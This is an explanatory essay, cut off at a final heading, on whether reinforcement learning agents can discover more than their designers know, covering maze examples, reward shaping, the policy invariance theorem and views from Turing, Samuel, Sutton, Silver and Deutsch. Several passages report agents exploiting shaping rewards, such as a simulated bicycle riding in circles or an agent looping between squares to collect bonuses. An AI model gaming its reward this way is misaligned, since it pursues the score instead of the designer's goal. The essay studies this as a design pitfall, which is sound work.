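# Can a reinforcement learning agent go beyond what its designer knows? How training signals limit discovery, and how exploration may lift the limit

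## What is the difference between learning what a designer knows and discovering how a domain works?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving scores for the results. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, describes it as a class of methods for problems in which an agent interacts with an external environment and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have used it to train players of board games and video games, robot controllers and, more recently, language models.

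People decide what earns a reward, and usually much more, such as which examples the program sees and which tasks it practises on. A trained program may therefore have learned only what its designer already understood about the task, perhaps applying that knowledge faster and with fewer mistakes than the designer could. Or it may have learned how the task itself works, including parts the designer never understood. An observer cannot tell from a high score which has happened.

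### The basic concepts, in one small maze

A simple example is a maze drawn on a grid, with one start and one exit. The agent is the program that moves through the maze, and the environment is the maze and the rules that determine what each move does. On each turn the agent takes one action, which is a step north, south, east or west. A step into a wall normally leaves the agent where it was.

Two routes lead out. The designer knows only the first, which takes fourteen moves. The second takes eight. Two moves along the first route, a stretch of wall is really a swinging panel. It gives way after three pushes in a row, and the third push carries the agent through. The exit is three moves beyond. If the agent does anything else between pushes, the panel swings back.

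A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. Here, the state is the agent's square and how far the panel has moved. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy.

The reward is a number that arrives after each action. Suppose the designer pays 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), with later rewards weighted less:

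G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the familiar route earns 0.9¹³, or about 0.25, and the route through the panel earns 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. So the designer's reward already favours the shortcut, although the designer doesn't know the shortcut exists. If the environment or the policy involves chance, the aim is the highest average return.

None of this helps unless the agent pushes the panel. An agent that has found one way out can keep using it, which researchers call exploiting, or try something that looks worse in case it turns out better, which they call exploring. Exploring reduces reward in the short run and can fail for a very long time. In the maze, an agent that moves entirely at random will get through the panel on one visit in 64, since it must pick the right one of four moves three times in a row. An agent that has settled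 on the familiar route, and makes a random move only one turn in ten, pushes the panel with probability 1/40 each turn, so it will get through on roughly one visit in 64,000.

### Where the designer's knowledge comes in

*Learning*, a page from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, distinguishes knowledge that the designer gives an agent from knowledge that the agent learns from data and past experience. The page also lists issues that blur this distinction, including what data to collect, how to represent the data and which biases the learning method should have, all of which someone must decide before learning starts.

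In the maze, the designer's knowledge reaches the agent most obviously through the reward. It also reaches the agent through demonstrations, in which the agent copies the designer's familiar route, and through the features and moves the designer makes available. If the designer removes every step into a wall, reasonably assuming that such steps waste time, the agent can't open the panel. The designer's knowledge can also limit practice tasks. If the agent trains in a simulation that the designer drew from an old floor plan, and the plan shows solid wall where the panel is, no amount of practice there will reveal the shortcut. Finally, the agent may start with a policy from earlier training, say on records of people walking through buildings. People seldom push a wall three times, so the agent is unlikely to try it at first.

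All of these are training signals in the broad sense of anything the designer supplies that steers learning. They differ in how much of the designer's understanding they contain. The table lists them from weakly encoded signals, which specify only the result the designer wants, to strongly encoded ones, which specify how to act.

| Signal | What the designer must know to write it | What happens to the panel route |
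|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the exit, otherwise 0 | What counts as success | It earns the most, if the agent finds it |
| A small payment for getting closer to the exit | Roughly where the exit lies | It depends on how the designer sets the payments |
| A person's verdict on which of two runs is better | How to recognise a good run | It depends on what the person can see and understand |
| A payment for each square of the familiar route | One complete route | It can lose to the familiar route |
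| The right move in every square, to copy | What to do everywhere | It counts as an error |

The first row is an outcome reward, and the second and fourth are shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for steps that the designer believes lead to the result. Existing theory covers when shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The order of the rows is rough, and a person's verdict is particularly hard to place because it may contain very little about how to act and still depend entirely on what that person can notice.

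Strongly encoding the designer's knowledge can be the right choice. If the familiar route were the shortest, copying it would be the quickest way to train the agent, and the agent would miss no better route. Strong encoding causes problems only where the designer's knowledge is wrong or incomplete, but in most domains worth training an agent for, the designer cannot be sure where that is.

### Three limits

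An agent can miss the panel for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The division below is meant for clarity and is not a standard taxonomy.

A limit of the objective means that the best behaviour under the training signal is worse than the best behaviour in the domain. Suppose that, in the fourth row of the table, the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for the first step onto each of the thirteen squares between start and exit on the familiar route, on top of the reward of 1 for getting out. The familiar route now has a return of 1.00. The panel route earns two of the small rewards and then the exit reward, for a return of about 0.67. An agent that tries both routes and compares their returns correctly will choose the familiar route, even though it is slower, and more training will only strengthen that choice.

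With a limit of search, the better behaviour would score higher, but the agent never tries it. The agent that explores one move in ten under the plain exit reward has this problem. The panel would earn more reward as soon as the agent tried it, but odds of one in 64,000 keep the agent on the familiar route. More time helps, and so does a better way of exploring. If the agent settled on the familiar route because the designer demonstrated it, then a strongly encoded signal early in training has caused a limit of search later on, even though the designer has since switched to a weakly encoded one.

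A limit of judgement arises when the agent tries the better behaviour but whoever scores it cannot tell that it is better. Suppose the agent submits written directions, and the designer marks them against the floor plan without running them. The designer gives the directions for the shortcut zero because they contain three steps into what the plan shows as solid wall. In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) made the similar point that we can always build a generator that will eventually produce the right answer, but we can't always build a test that will recognise it.

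The line between a limit of judgement and a limit of the objective is not perfectly sharp. Once the designer's marks become the agent's reward, the panel route earns less reward, and the agent can't tell which limit is the reason. The distinction is still useful because the designer should change the rewards when the objective is the limit, but needs a way to check the directions when judgement is. Here, running the directions and counting the moves would be enough.

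### Whose knowledge does a trained system show?

When a trained system performs well, did its knowledge come from the designer or from the domain? This question has no single accepted name. It comes up in work on knowledge representation, the measurement of intelligence and artificial evolution, and it underlies Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which is about research strategy. Writers in these fields have proposed rather different tests for where the knowledge came from.

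Dietterich's paper, the oldest of the three considered here, builds on a proposal by Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, to describe programs at a "knowledge level". An observer watches what a system does and credits it with whatever goals and knowledge would make that behaviour rational, regardless of how the program stores or computes anything. The observer also credits the system with everything that follows logically from what it knows, however long the deduction might take. Learning at the knowledge level then means that the system can later answer every question it could answer before, and at least one more.

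Dietterich applied this to learning programs of the day and arrived at three classes.

- Symbol level learning makes a system faster without adding knowledge. The program LEX solved integrals. It began with the standard operations of calculus and a search that would, given enough time, solve any solvable integral, and practice gave it rules of thumb about which operation to try first.
- Deductive knowledge level learning adds knowledge that comes in from outside. The database program MRS, once somebody had typed in that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, could confirm that Socrates is mortal. It had nothing to offer about Homer until somebody typed in that Homer is a man too.
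- Nondeductive knowledge level learning goes beyond what the inputs imply. From 290 examples of diseased soybean plants, the program AQ11 produced general rules for diagnosing 15 diseases. No collection of examples logically entails such rules, so the program made what Dietterich calls an inductive leap.

An agent that has a complete map of the maze, including the panel, and learns to plan faster resembles LEX. An agent that is told about the panel resembles MRS. An agent that gets through one panel and concludes that every stretch of wall of that colour will open makes the same kind of leap as AQ11.

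A program can improve enormously without gaining any knowledge beyond what was implicit in it at the start, so improvement alone is no evidence of discovery. But whether a system learns anything new depends on where one draws its boundary. LEX as a whole learns nothing new, while the part of LEX that stores the rules of thumb does. A chess grand master who knew the rules on the first day already "knew" perfect chess, because the rules logically imply it, so years of study count as symbol level learning only. The same applies to a program like Arthur Samuel's early checkers player. Dietterich calls this result very unsatisfying and proposes splitting the player in two, with the rules in one part and a growing store of recognised positions in the other.

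Dietterich's repair does not resolve the difficulty, at least for the present question. If we apply the same standard to the designer, anyone who can write down the rules of chess also knows how to play it perfectly. No agent could then surpass its designer in any game whose rules the designer had programmed. People who ask whether a machine has found something its makers did not know cannot mean "know" in this sense.

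In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, a later rewrite of the 1986 paper, Dietterich points out that knowledge in this sense can be completely inaccurate, because the description leaves out the environment. The 1986 paper gives an extreme example, an imaginary program called HL that generates random strings, interprets them as sentences of logic, and adds to its beliefs any that do not contradict them. HL qualifies as a nondeductive learner in that paper. The rewrite also requires input from the environment, though it counts a source of randomness as input. The classification can therefore show that something is new to the system, but not that the system has discovered how a domain works.

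Even when a program makes a genuine inductive leap, its conclusion may reflect what its designer knows. In one example, the program ID3 receives a small red square labeled "pretty" and a large black square labeled "ugly". It concludes that red things are pretty and black things are ugly, though size would have separated the examples equally well. The choice between color and size depends on the list of features and the program's preference for the smallest decision tree, both of which people chose. Dietterich wonders whether the people who pick the features for these programs are drawing on their own knowledge of the right answer.

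François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because developers can produce skill through built-in knowledge or practice. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". As an example of skill from practice, Chollet describes a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations, each with a suitable action, and answers any new situation with the action for the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table could "solve" any video game, but it would have almost no ability to cope with anything outside the data.

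On this account, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the new tasks are to generalise to. A maze agent that has memorised a move for every square over a million runs is skilled, but it may be useless if the exit moves. Chollet also separates two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations that the system has not met. Developer-aware generalisation, the kind that matters here, is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Chollet notes that the two become equivalent if the developer counts as part of the system. This is Dietterich's boundary problem again, but here there is a sensible place to draw the boundary.

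This test is the most useful one for guarding against false credit. It tells an evaluator what to control for, and it explains why a score on a task that the developers knew in advance proves little. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. The more serious problem here is that an agent can make a discovery without scoring well on Chollet's measure. Suppose the random agent blunders through the panel after thousands of runs and remembers the way. Chollet's measure would rate it low because it learned very inefficiently, yet it has found a fact about the maze that its designer did not know.

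The third test comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In *Hans Ulrich Obrist Interview with David Deutsch*, he considers a robot whose walking program comes from simulated evolution. The procedure varies the program at random, keeps whichever version walked the furthest (perhaps an inch at first), varies that one, and repeats until the robot walks quite well. Deutsch thinks that all the new knowledge arose in the mind of the graduate student who wrote the evolution program, although many people would say that the walk evolved. His evidence is that the robot never walks any better afterwards and will never learn to climb stairs, even though its hardware could do so with the right program.

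Newell had made a related point, which Dietterich quotes in his rewrite. If rearranging a program makes it produce a new action, extra knowledge has probably come "from the mind of the programmer who did the rearranging". Both remarks rightly direct attention to what a system achieves after people stop adjusting it. If a system kept acquiring abilities nobody had planned for, without anyone intervening, it would be hard to explain as a copy of its designer's understanding.

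The inference from the fact that the robot stops improving is much weaker. The procedure rewards distance walked, so a robot that practises on a flat floor gains nothing by being able to climb, and its failure on stairs may be a limit of the objective. It may also be a limit of the search, if small random changes to the present gait never produce a better one. Neither explanation implies that the student knew how to make the robot walk. The maze agent also stops improving once it has found the panel, because no shorter route exists, and its designer still doesn't know how it gets out so quickly. Deutsch could reply that the student's knowledge lies in the design of the program, not in any gait the student could describe. That may well be right, but a plateau is poor evidence for it. Testing it would require removing the design piece by piece, so that the evolutionary procedure has less and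 less to start from, and seeing at what point the robot no longer learns to walk.

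## Why do some researchers think human knowledge holds learning machines back?

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. For the next century or so, people who took up her remark mostly argued about whether a machine could ever go beyond what its makers put into it. Some reinforcement learning researchers now go further and claim that the human knowledge in a learning machine is what stops it from improving.

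### A draughts program that beat its author

Turing (1950) replies to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He accepts that she had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but argues that this doesn't show nobody could build one. He answers the related claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that no one can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. He also rejects the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, since machines often surprise him because he is hasty in calculating what they will do. He attributes that claim to the assumption that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Dietterich's example of a chess player who "knew" perfect chess on learning the rules depends on the same assumption.

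Turing also noticed that a teacher can convey little through rewards. He writes that without another channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In the maze, the exit reward shows only whether the agent got out, which is at most one bit per run. A demonstration of the familiar route can carry 28 bits, since each of its fourteen moves is in one of four directions. Turing concluded that a teacher also needs other channels, such as orders in a symbolic language.

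His bound limits only what the teacher passes on, and a pupil can also learn by watching what its own actions do. If an agent's skill contains far more detail than its rewards could have carried, the rest must have come from the environment or from what the designer built in.

A test case arrived within the decade. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported in 1959 that his draughts program had learned to play better than he did after 8 or 10 hours of machine time. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach with a weighted sum:

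score = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + …

Each x measures some feature of the board, such as which side has more pieces, and each c is a weight. The program picked its move assuming the opponent would always make the most damaging reply. As it learned, it adjusted the weights.

Samuel gave his program the rules of draughts and a list of features that he thought were related to winning. He left it to find most of the weights, and even whether a feature was good or bad. He deliberately withheld standard openings and other human knowledge of playing technique. But he had to supply what he calls a sense of direction. Two kings against one is a winning position almost wherever the pieces stand, so every move seemed to lead to a win and nothing in the scores favoured finishing the game. Samuel solved this by slightly reducing a position's score for each move needed to reach it, much as the discount factor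 does in the maze. His attempts to score positions without the ordinary concepts of draughts all failed.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that learning programs of this kind had settled Lovelace's question. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejects the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He argues that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. He concedes that the program's list of features is rigid, but sees originality in its tactics and even in the weights it learns.

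Samuel rejected this view in *Science* a few months later, although his own program was the best evidence for it. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of his reply. He writes that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's intentions, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

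Samuel and Wiener hardly disagree about what the program did. Samuel's reply is convincing as a claim about purposes, because he had told the program that having more pieces is good. He notes in his 1959 paper that with the sign reversed, it would have learned to play a better and better game of give-away. The reply is much weaker as a claim about skill, because nobody put the final weights in. They follow from Samuel's rules and the games the program played only in the sense that perfect chess follows from the rules of chess. Samuel's later comments fit this reading. In notes on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still complains of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", but he readily accepts that computers will take over many tasks once thought to need a person.

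Beating Samuel did not require very strong play. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program's fame left the false impression that draughts was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. Still, Samuel lost to his own program, so he cannot have given it all of its skill. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) drew the same conclusion, writing that the cliché that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do had "begun to wear thin".

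The program also shows how a designer's choices can hold a learner back. Wiener reports that the draughts programs of the day were clumsy at finishing a game because their designers had them follow one strategy throughout, although a nearly empty board calls for a different one. Practice could not fix this, since the program could adjust its weights but could not use different weights at different stages. But when Samuel removed the human concepts altogether, he got nothing that worked.

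### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, uses the history of the field to decide between these two considerations. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he sees repeated over seventy years. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at once, but later the system stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who instead relied on search and learning, two methods that keep improving with more computation.

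He gives four cases.

- In chess, the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search.
- In speech recognition, programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models in the 1970s, and deep learning has since moved further in the same direction.
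- In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solids. Modern neural networks have dropped all of that and perform much better.

Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. A researcher who treats the available computation as fixed can improve a system only by adding knowledge, which is sensible over the length of one project. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the systems that can use it perform best. Sutton says knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but in practice they compete for researchers' time, people grow attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. He concludes that we should want agents "that can discover like we can", rather than fill them with what we have already discovered.

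Samuel's experience supports part of Sutton's argument. Samuel expected what he called the neural-net approach, in which rewards and punishments train a randomly connected network, to lead to general-purpose learning machines one day. He rejected it because the networks that anyone could build in 1959 were far too small. He chose a method that needed reprogramming for each new task because it would work on the machines he had. He was knowingly following almost exactly the short-term reasoning that Sutton describes.

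The essay is about research strategy, though, and it doesn't establish that a particular agent with human knowledge built in has a limit. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, so its victory is evidence for search, not for discovery through experience. Speech recognition is also an awkward example, because the winning systems learned from large collections of recorded human speech. They contained less of what linguists believed but still plenty of human behaviour. A language model trained on human-written text can likewise be seen as a success for computation over hand-built knowledge, and also as the most thoroughly human-derived system anyone has made.

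The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within the month, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He denies Sutton's premise that the winning systems did without human knowledge. The standard networks for labelling images are convolutional, which means people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation. People also design the network's layout. Brooks therefore thinks human ingenuity has moved from one part of the system to another. He adds that the growth in cheap computation, on which Sutton's explanation rests, is slowing.

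Brooks is right about convolution, and Sutton's own text partly supports him. Sutton writes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances, but three paragraphs later he lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Convolution builds in a symmetry, because it treats an object the same way after it moves across the picture. A defender of Sutton could answer that this symmetry is very general, which seems to me the better version of his position. Built-in knowledge does no harm where it is true of the whole domain. In the maze, a rule that the agent can't leave the grid would save time and rule out nothing useful, while a rule that pushing walls is pointless would keep the agent from finding the panel. But both rules would have looked equally safe to the designer.

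Andrey Kurenkov had already objected to the opposite extreme, learning from scratch. *Reinforcement Learning's Foundational Flaw* (2018), his essay in the online magazine *The Gradient*, compares it to learning a board game from a friend who won't explain the rules, so that the player must work everything out by playing and losing. When people can, they instead use explanations and what they know from other games. Kurenkov denies that starting with nothing is a sensible default, and Turing's arithmetic about rewards supports him. But his argument is about how slowly such an agent learns, and a slow learner may still end up further ahead than a quick one. The argument weakens Sutton's conclusion only where learning is so slow that the agent never makes real progress, as Samuel found when he removed the concepts of draughts.

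### Judging an action before its consequences

Six years after "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, located the limit more exactly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They place it in the reward. Their argument has the following steps.

1. People usually train language models on human prejudgement. An expert looks at an answer, or at several, and decides which is good without waiting to see what would happen if someone acted on it.
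2. A reward of this kind cannot favour a strategy that the expert undervalues, so the agent will not learn the strategy even if it stumbles on it.
3. A grounded reward comes from a measured consequence in the environment. It favours a strategy that works, whether or not anyone expected it to work.
4. So an agent needs grounded rewards to discover ideas that go far beyond existing human knowledge.

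A grounded reward can still come from a person. In one of the paper's examples, an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it gives a prejudgement, while a person who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward. In the maze, scoring written directions against the floor plan is prejudgement, and following them to see where they lead gives a grounded reward. Grounding is therefore a good remedy for a limit of judgement.

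Silver and Sutton describe the limit more strictly in some places than in others. They first say that prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", but later drop the "usually" and say that agents whose training is centred on human data cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. The weaker statement is easier to defend, because an expert may recognise a good idea without being able to produce it, and then the agent can surpass the expert who is judging it. The limit holds only if the best strategies look bad to the judge. That is surely true of some strategies in some fields, but we can't tell from the argument how common it is.

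A grounded reward can still reflect the designer's beliefs. The small rewards for squares on the familiar route were grounded, since the agent really did step on those squares, yet they favoured the slower route. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent looking for stronger materials could take its reward from a materials simulator. But a simulator contains the equations that its designers believed, so the agent would get no reward for strength that came from an effect missing from those equations. Even an ideal reward doesn't remove the limit of search, because an agent with settled habits may never try the strategy that would bring the most reward. Silver and Sutton accept this, at least implicitly, when they call for new methods of exploration.

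They also propose that a neural network choose and combine the signals that make up the reward, and change its choices if the user becomes dissatisfied. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for a user learning Spanish, on exam results. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with the user's feedback on top and the measured signals beneath. The proposal is sensible, but it allows prejudgement to return. If the user reports how fit they feel after six months, the feedback is grounded in the plan's results. If they complain in the first week because the training plan looks absurd, they are judging the plan before its consequences, and the reward will shift away from a plan that may have been excellent. People have good reasons for wanting the power to object, including safety, but using it this way prevents some of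 the discovery that the scheme is supposed to allow.

The paper's main recent evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language a computer can check. AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker, which accepted any valid proof, however strange it looked. Silver and Sutton credit it with the first medal-level result by a program at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof is good evidence for grounded rewards but not for discarding human knowledge, and Silver and Sutton don't claim otherwise. Kurenkov's objection therefore largely doesn't apply to this paper, because an agent can start from what people know as long as something other than human opinion decides what it learns next.

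Silver and Sutton also argue from history. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, they say, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Without contact with the world, such an agent would remain an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The example is fair, but it counts against any strong claim that inherited knowledge is itself the obstacle. The physicists who replaced Newtonian mechanics had all learned it as students. They got past it because they could run experiments whose results didn't depend on what their teachers thought.

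According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website, Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a company he founded, Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round reported at around one billion dollars. Sutton has been presenting the paper's case in public, including in a talk that the Canadian institute Amii published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Investors take the argument seriously, but their funding is not evidence that it is right. The strongest evidence would be an agent's strategy that experts rated poorly in advance, that a grounded reward favoured anyway, and that worked outside the training environment.

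### Deutsch's case against any external reward

David Deutsch, the physicist who doubted that the walking robot's program had created any knowledge of its own, would not accept grounded rewards either. His 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create new explanations as people do. He argues that such a program could have no fixed test of success. People looking for understanding don't search for something specified beforehand, because objectives are ideas too, and they invent and improve them along the way. If a stream of outside rewards dominated the program's decisions, it could never replace its objective with a better one. Deutsch calls this "poison" to an AGI, and he concludes that programmers who want to build one will have to stop defining an objective and training a program to meet it.

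He uses chess to show the difference. He says every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design has come from confining their search more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a win. This works very well when winning is the only aim. But an AGI could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or to invent a new game. A chess program can't come up with such ideas because its designers have excluded them.

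Deutsch thus denies Silver and Sutton's assumption that a good enough reward can come from outside the agent. His objection applies whether the reward comes from an expert's opinion or a blood test. Silver and Sutton mention the opposing hypothesis, that a single simple reward in a rich enough environment may be enough for broad intelligence, because achieving even a simple goal there takes so many different skills. They can also point out that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, found new strategies for chess and Go although its goal never changed. Deutsch can accept that, since he doesn't object to fixed goals for ordinary AI. An agent may discover a great deal about how to reach a goal and still be unable to ask whether the goal was worth having. In the maze, the agent could find the panel, but it could not decide that mapping the whole building would be more useful than getting out.

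Deutsch's historical evidence is harder to accept. He says early humans were mentally capable of innovation for hundreds of thousands of years but hardly ever innovated, because their cultures used reward and punishment to make any departure from tradition unthinkable. The long stagnation may be real, but he is inferring its cause from the minds of people who left no record of their thoughts. Even if he is right, those cultures were suppressing new ideas in particular, which a reward for a stronger material or a valid proof would not do. Modern scientists work for salaries and prizes and can still change their aims. Deutsch could fairly answer that such rewards influence their decisions without dominating them, but then his objection is to how much control a reward has, and some training by reward might be harmless.

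Deutsch expects any testing during the creation of an AGI to risk being counterproductive, and he offers no other method of building one. Without tests, it is hard to see how programmers would know whether they were getting closer. Silver and Sutton's proposal has the advantage that people would notice if it failed. Deutsch's point about objectives still holds, because an agent that only optimises what someone else has specified depends on that person for its aims, even if it learns everything else for itself.

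## When does a reward stop an agent from finding something better?

Few designers take Deutsch's advice to give up objectives altogether. Most want the agent to reach an objective in a reasonable time, so they add shaping rewards for steps that seem to lead there. These extra rewards can greatly reduce the practice the agent needs. But they can also make the designer's solution earn the most reward, or discourage the agent from trying a better solution that would still earn more.

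### A bonus that changes the best route

To keep the arithmetic short, we can use a smaller maze than the one with the swinging panel. Two corridors lead from the start to the exit, one in six steps and the other in three, and the designer knows only about the six-step one. Neither corridor has side branches, and the agent can't step on any square twice. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and the discount factor is 0.9.

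Under the plain exit reward, the known route has a return of 0.9⁵, or 0.590, and the shortcut has a return of 0.9², or 0.81. Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each of the first five steps of the known route, hoping to speed things up. The return of that route becomes

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) + 0.9⁵ = 0.410 + 0.590 = 1.00

while the shortcut still earns 0.81. The best policy is now to follow the designer's route, which is the same limit of the objective that small bonuses created in the larger maze.

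Any bonus above about 0.054 per step would have had the same effect. The designer can't calculate this threshold in advance because it depends on the length of the shortcut, which the designer doesn't know.

Without the ban on revisiting squares, the agent could step back and forth between two squares of the known route and collect 0.1 each time. Doing so forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.00, the same as getting out. With a slightly larger bonus, the best policy would be never to leave.

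Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the rest.

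*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, illustrates the problem with a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Stepping forward and back therefore gives a total of 1, and an agent that repeats this enough times collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

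### The policy invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of shaping that can't have this effect. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is normally higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary one. Their theorem is that every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the other way round.

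The reason is easiest to see by adding up the extra rewards over one run. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the exit has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is the same for every route. Subtracting the same amount from every route's return can't change which route is best. In Klassen's example, suitable potentials add 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtract 3 from the reward for a step back. A trip there and back then has a total reward of −2, as it did without shaping.

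Klassen also points out that the same subtraction applies to any policy, so a nearly best policy stays nearly best. According to *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online course notes, Porteus obtained a result of this kind in 1975, 24 years before the 1999 paper.

The potential must be zero wherever a run ends. If a run can end in several places and the designer gives them different potentials, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) differs between them, and the designer is again rewarding the agent for reaching a preferred ending.

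The second half of the theorem, usually called necessity, is the claim that no other form of added reward has this guarantee, because any other form changes the best policy in at least one environment. The course notes call this a partial converse because the original proof relies on a technical assumption about the environment's transitions.

A designer who doesn't know the environment needs the protected form to be sure that a bonus preserves the best policies, but a bonus without that form can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a bonus of 0.05 per step on the known route lacks the protected form, but the route then earns only 0.795, so the shortcut remains best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. But to use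 that larger set safely, the designer of the maze would already have to know about the shortcut.

### How an agent can abandon the best route

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the best, but not that an agent will find it. Suppose the designer sets the potential of each square on the known route to the return from following that route to the end. The start gets 0.59, and the next squares get 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The exit gets zero. The two squares of the shortcut also get zero, because the designer knows nothing about them.

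Every step of the known route now gives a reward of 0. At each step before the last, the potential rises just enough to offset the discount. At the last step, the agent gains 1 for the exit and loses 1 in potential. On the shortcut, the three steps give rewards of −0.59, 0 and 1. With discounting, the total is −0.59 + 0.81, or 0.22. The shortcut is still better by the same margin as under the plain reward, as the theorem implies.

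Whether the agent takes the shortcut depends on how it learns. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the return that will follow each action in each state. This estimate is called a Q-value. After every step, the agent moves the Q-value of the action it took towards the reward it just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. Suppose all Q-values start at zero, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, tosses a coin when two are equal, and replaces the old Q-value entirely with the new one.

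The first time this agent tries the shortcut, its estimate for the opening step falls to −0.59, because it has not yet learned that the later steps lead to a reward. It continues to the exit, collects a reward of 1 and credits it to the last step. Back at the start, its estimate is still −0.59 for the shortcut and 0 for the known route, so it takes the known route on this and every later run, even though the shortcut is better.

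With the plain exit reward, the same agent would settle on the shortcut about 86% of the time. Its estimates for the two routes stay tied at zero until the exit reward has spread back to the start, one square per run, and while they are tied the agent picks a route by coin toss. The reward reaches the start after three runs through the shortcut or six along the known route. The agent therefore settles on the known route only if the coin picks it six times before picking the shortcut three times, which happens in 37 cases out of 256. The other reward ranks the two routes in the same order, but it rules out discovering the shortcut for this agent.

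This is a limit of search, and it is easy to fix in such a small maze. If the agent chooses its first step at random in one run out of ten, it will enter the shortcut about once in twenty runs. It needs two more passes before the estimate turns positive, so it should recover after roughly forty runs. An agent that scored each route by the total return of a whole run would not have been misled, since it would have compared 0.22 with 0. The agent is more likely to stay stuck when the better behaviour requires a long series of unfamiliar steps, because random moves rarely complete the whole series, as with the panel that needed three pushes.

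### Shaping as a starting guess

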